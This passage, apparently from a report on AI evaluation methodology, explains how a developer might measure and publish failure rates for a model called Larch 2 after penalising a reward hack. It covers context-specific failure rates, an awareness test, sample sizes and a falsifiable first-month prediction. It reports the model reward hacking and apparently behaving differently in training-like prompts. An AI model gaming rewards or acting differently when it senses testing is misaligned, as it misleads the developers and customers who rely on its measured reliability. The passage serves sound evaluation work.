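| Prediction | A forecast that can turn out wrong lets outsiders check the whole measurement. | People will confirm failures in 0.2–0.8% of 20,000 runs sampled in the first month |

The developer could truthfully advertise Larch 2 by citing only the 95% figure. A customer who used it only for database migrations would then expect far fewer failures than one in 33 runs. The cue result would matter most to the developer, since it suggests the penalty suppressed the hack much better in ordinary prompts than in prompts like those in training.

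Most of the runs are for the baseline and the awareness test. The three main conditions take 10,000 runs each, and the smaller tests add about a thousand more. This is practical for tasks that take minutes. For tasks that take a day, a developer might have only a few hundred runs, and the intervals would be so wide that the estimates of worst-context rate, severity and perhaps efficacy would be little more than guesses. The table would still be worth publishing, because readers could see from the wide intervals how little the test had established.

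The developer can use the prediction to find out which entry was wrong. Suppose people confirm failures in 1.5% of real runs in the first month, almost four times the rate in the test. If the failures are concentrated in database migrations, and customers use Larch 2 for these much more than before, the input mix was wrong. If the rate is higher in every kind of task, the developer should suspect the test environment or the estimate of awareness. The developer can then rerun the month's tasks in the old environment to see whether the failures disappear.
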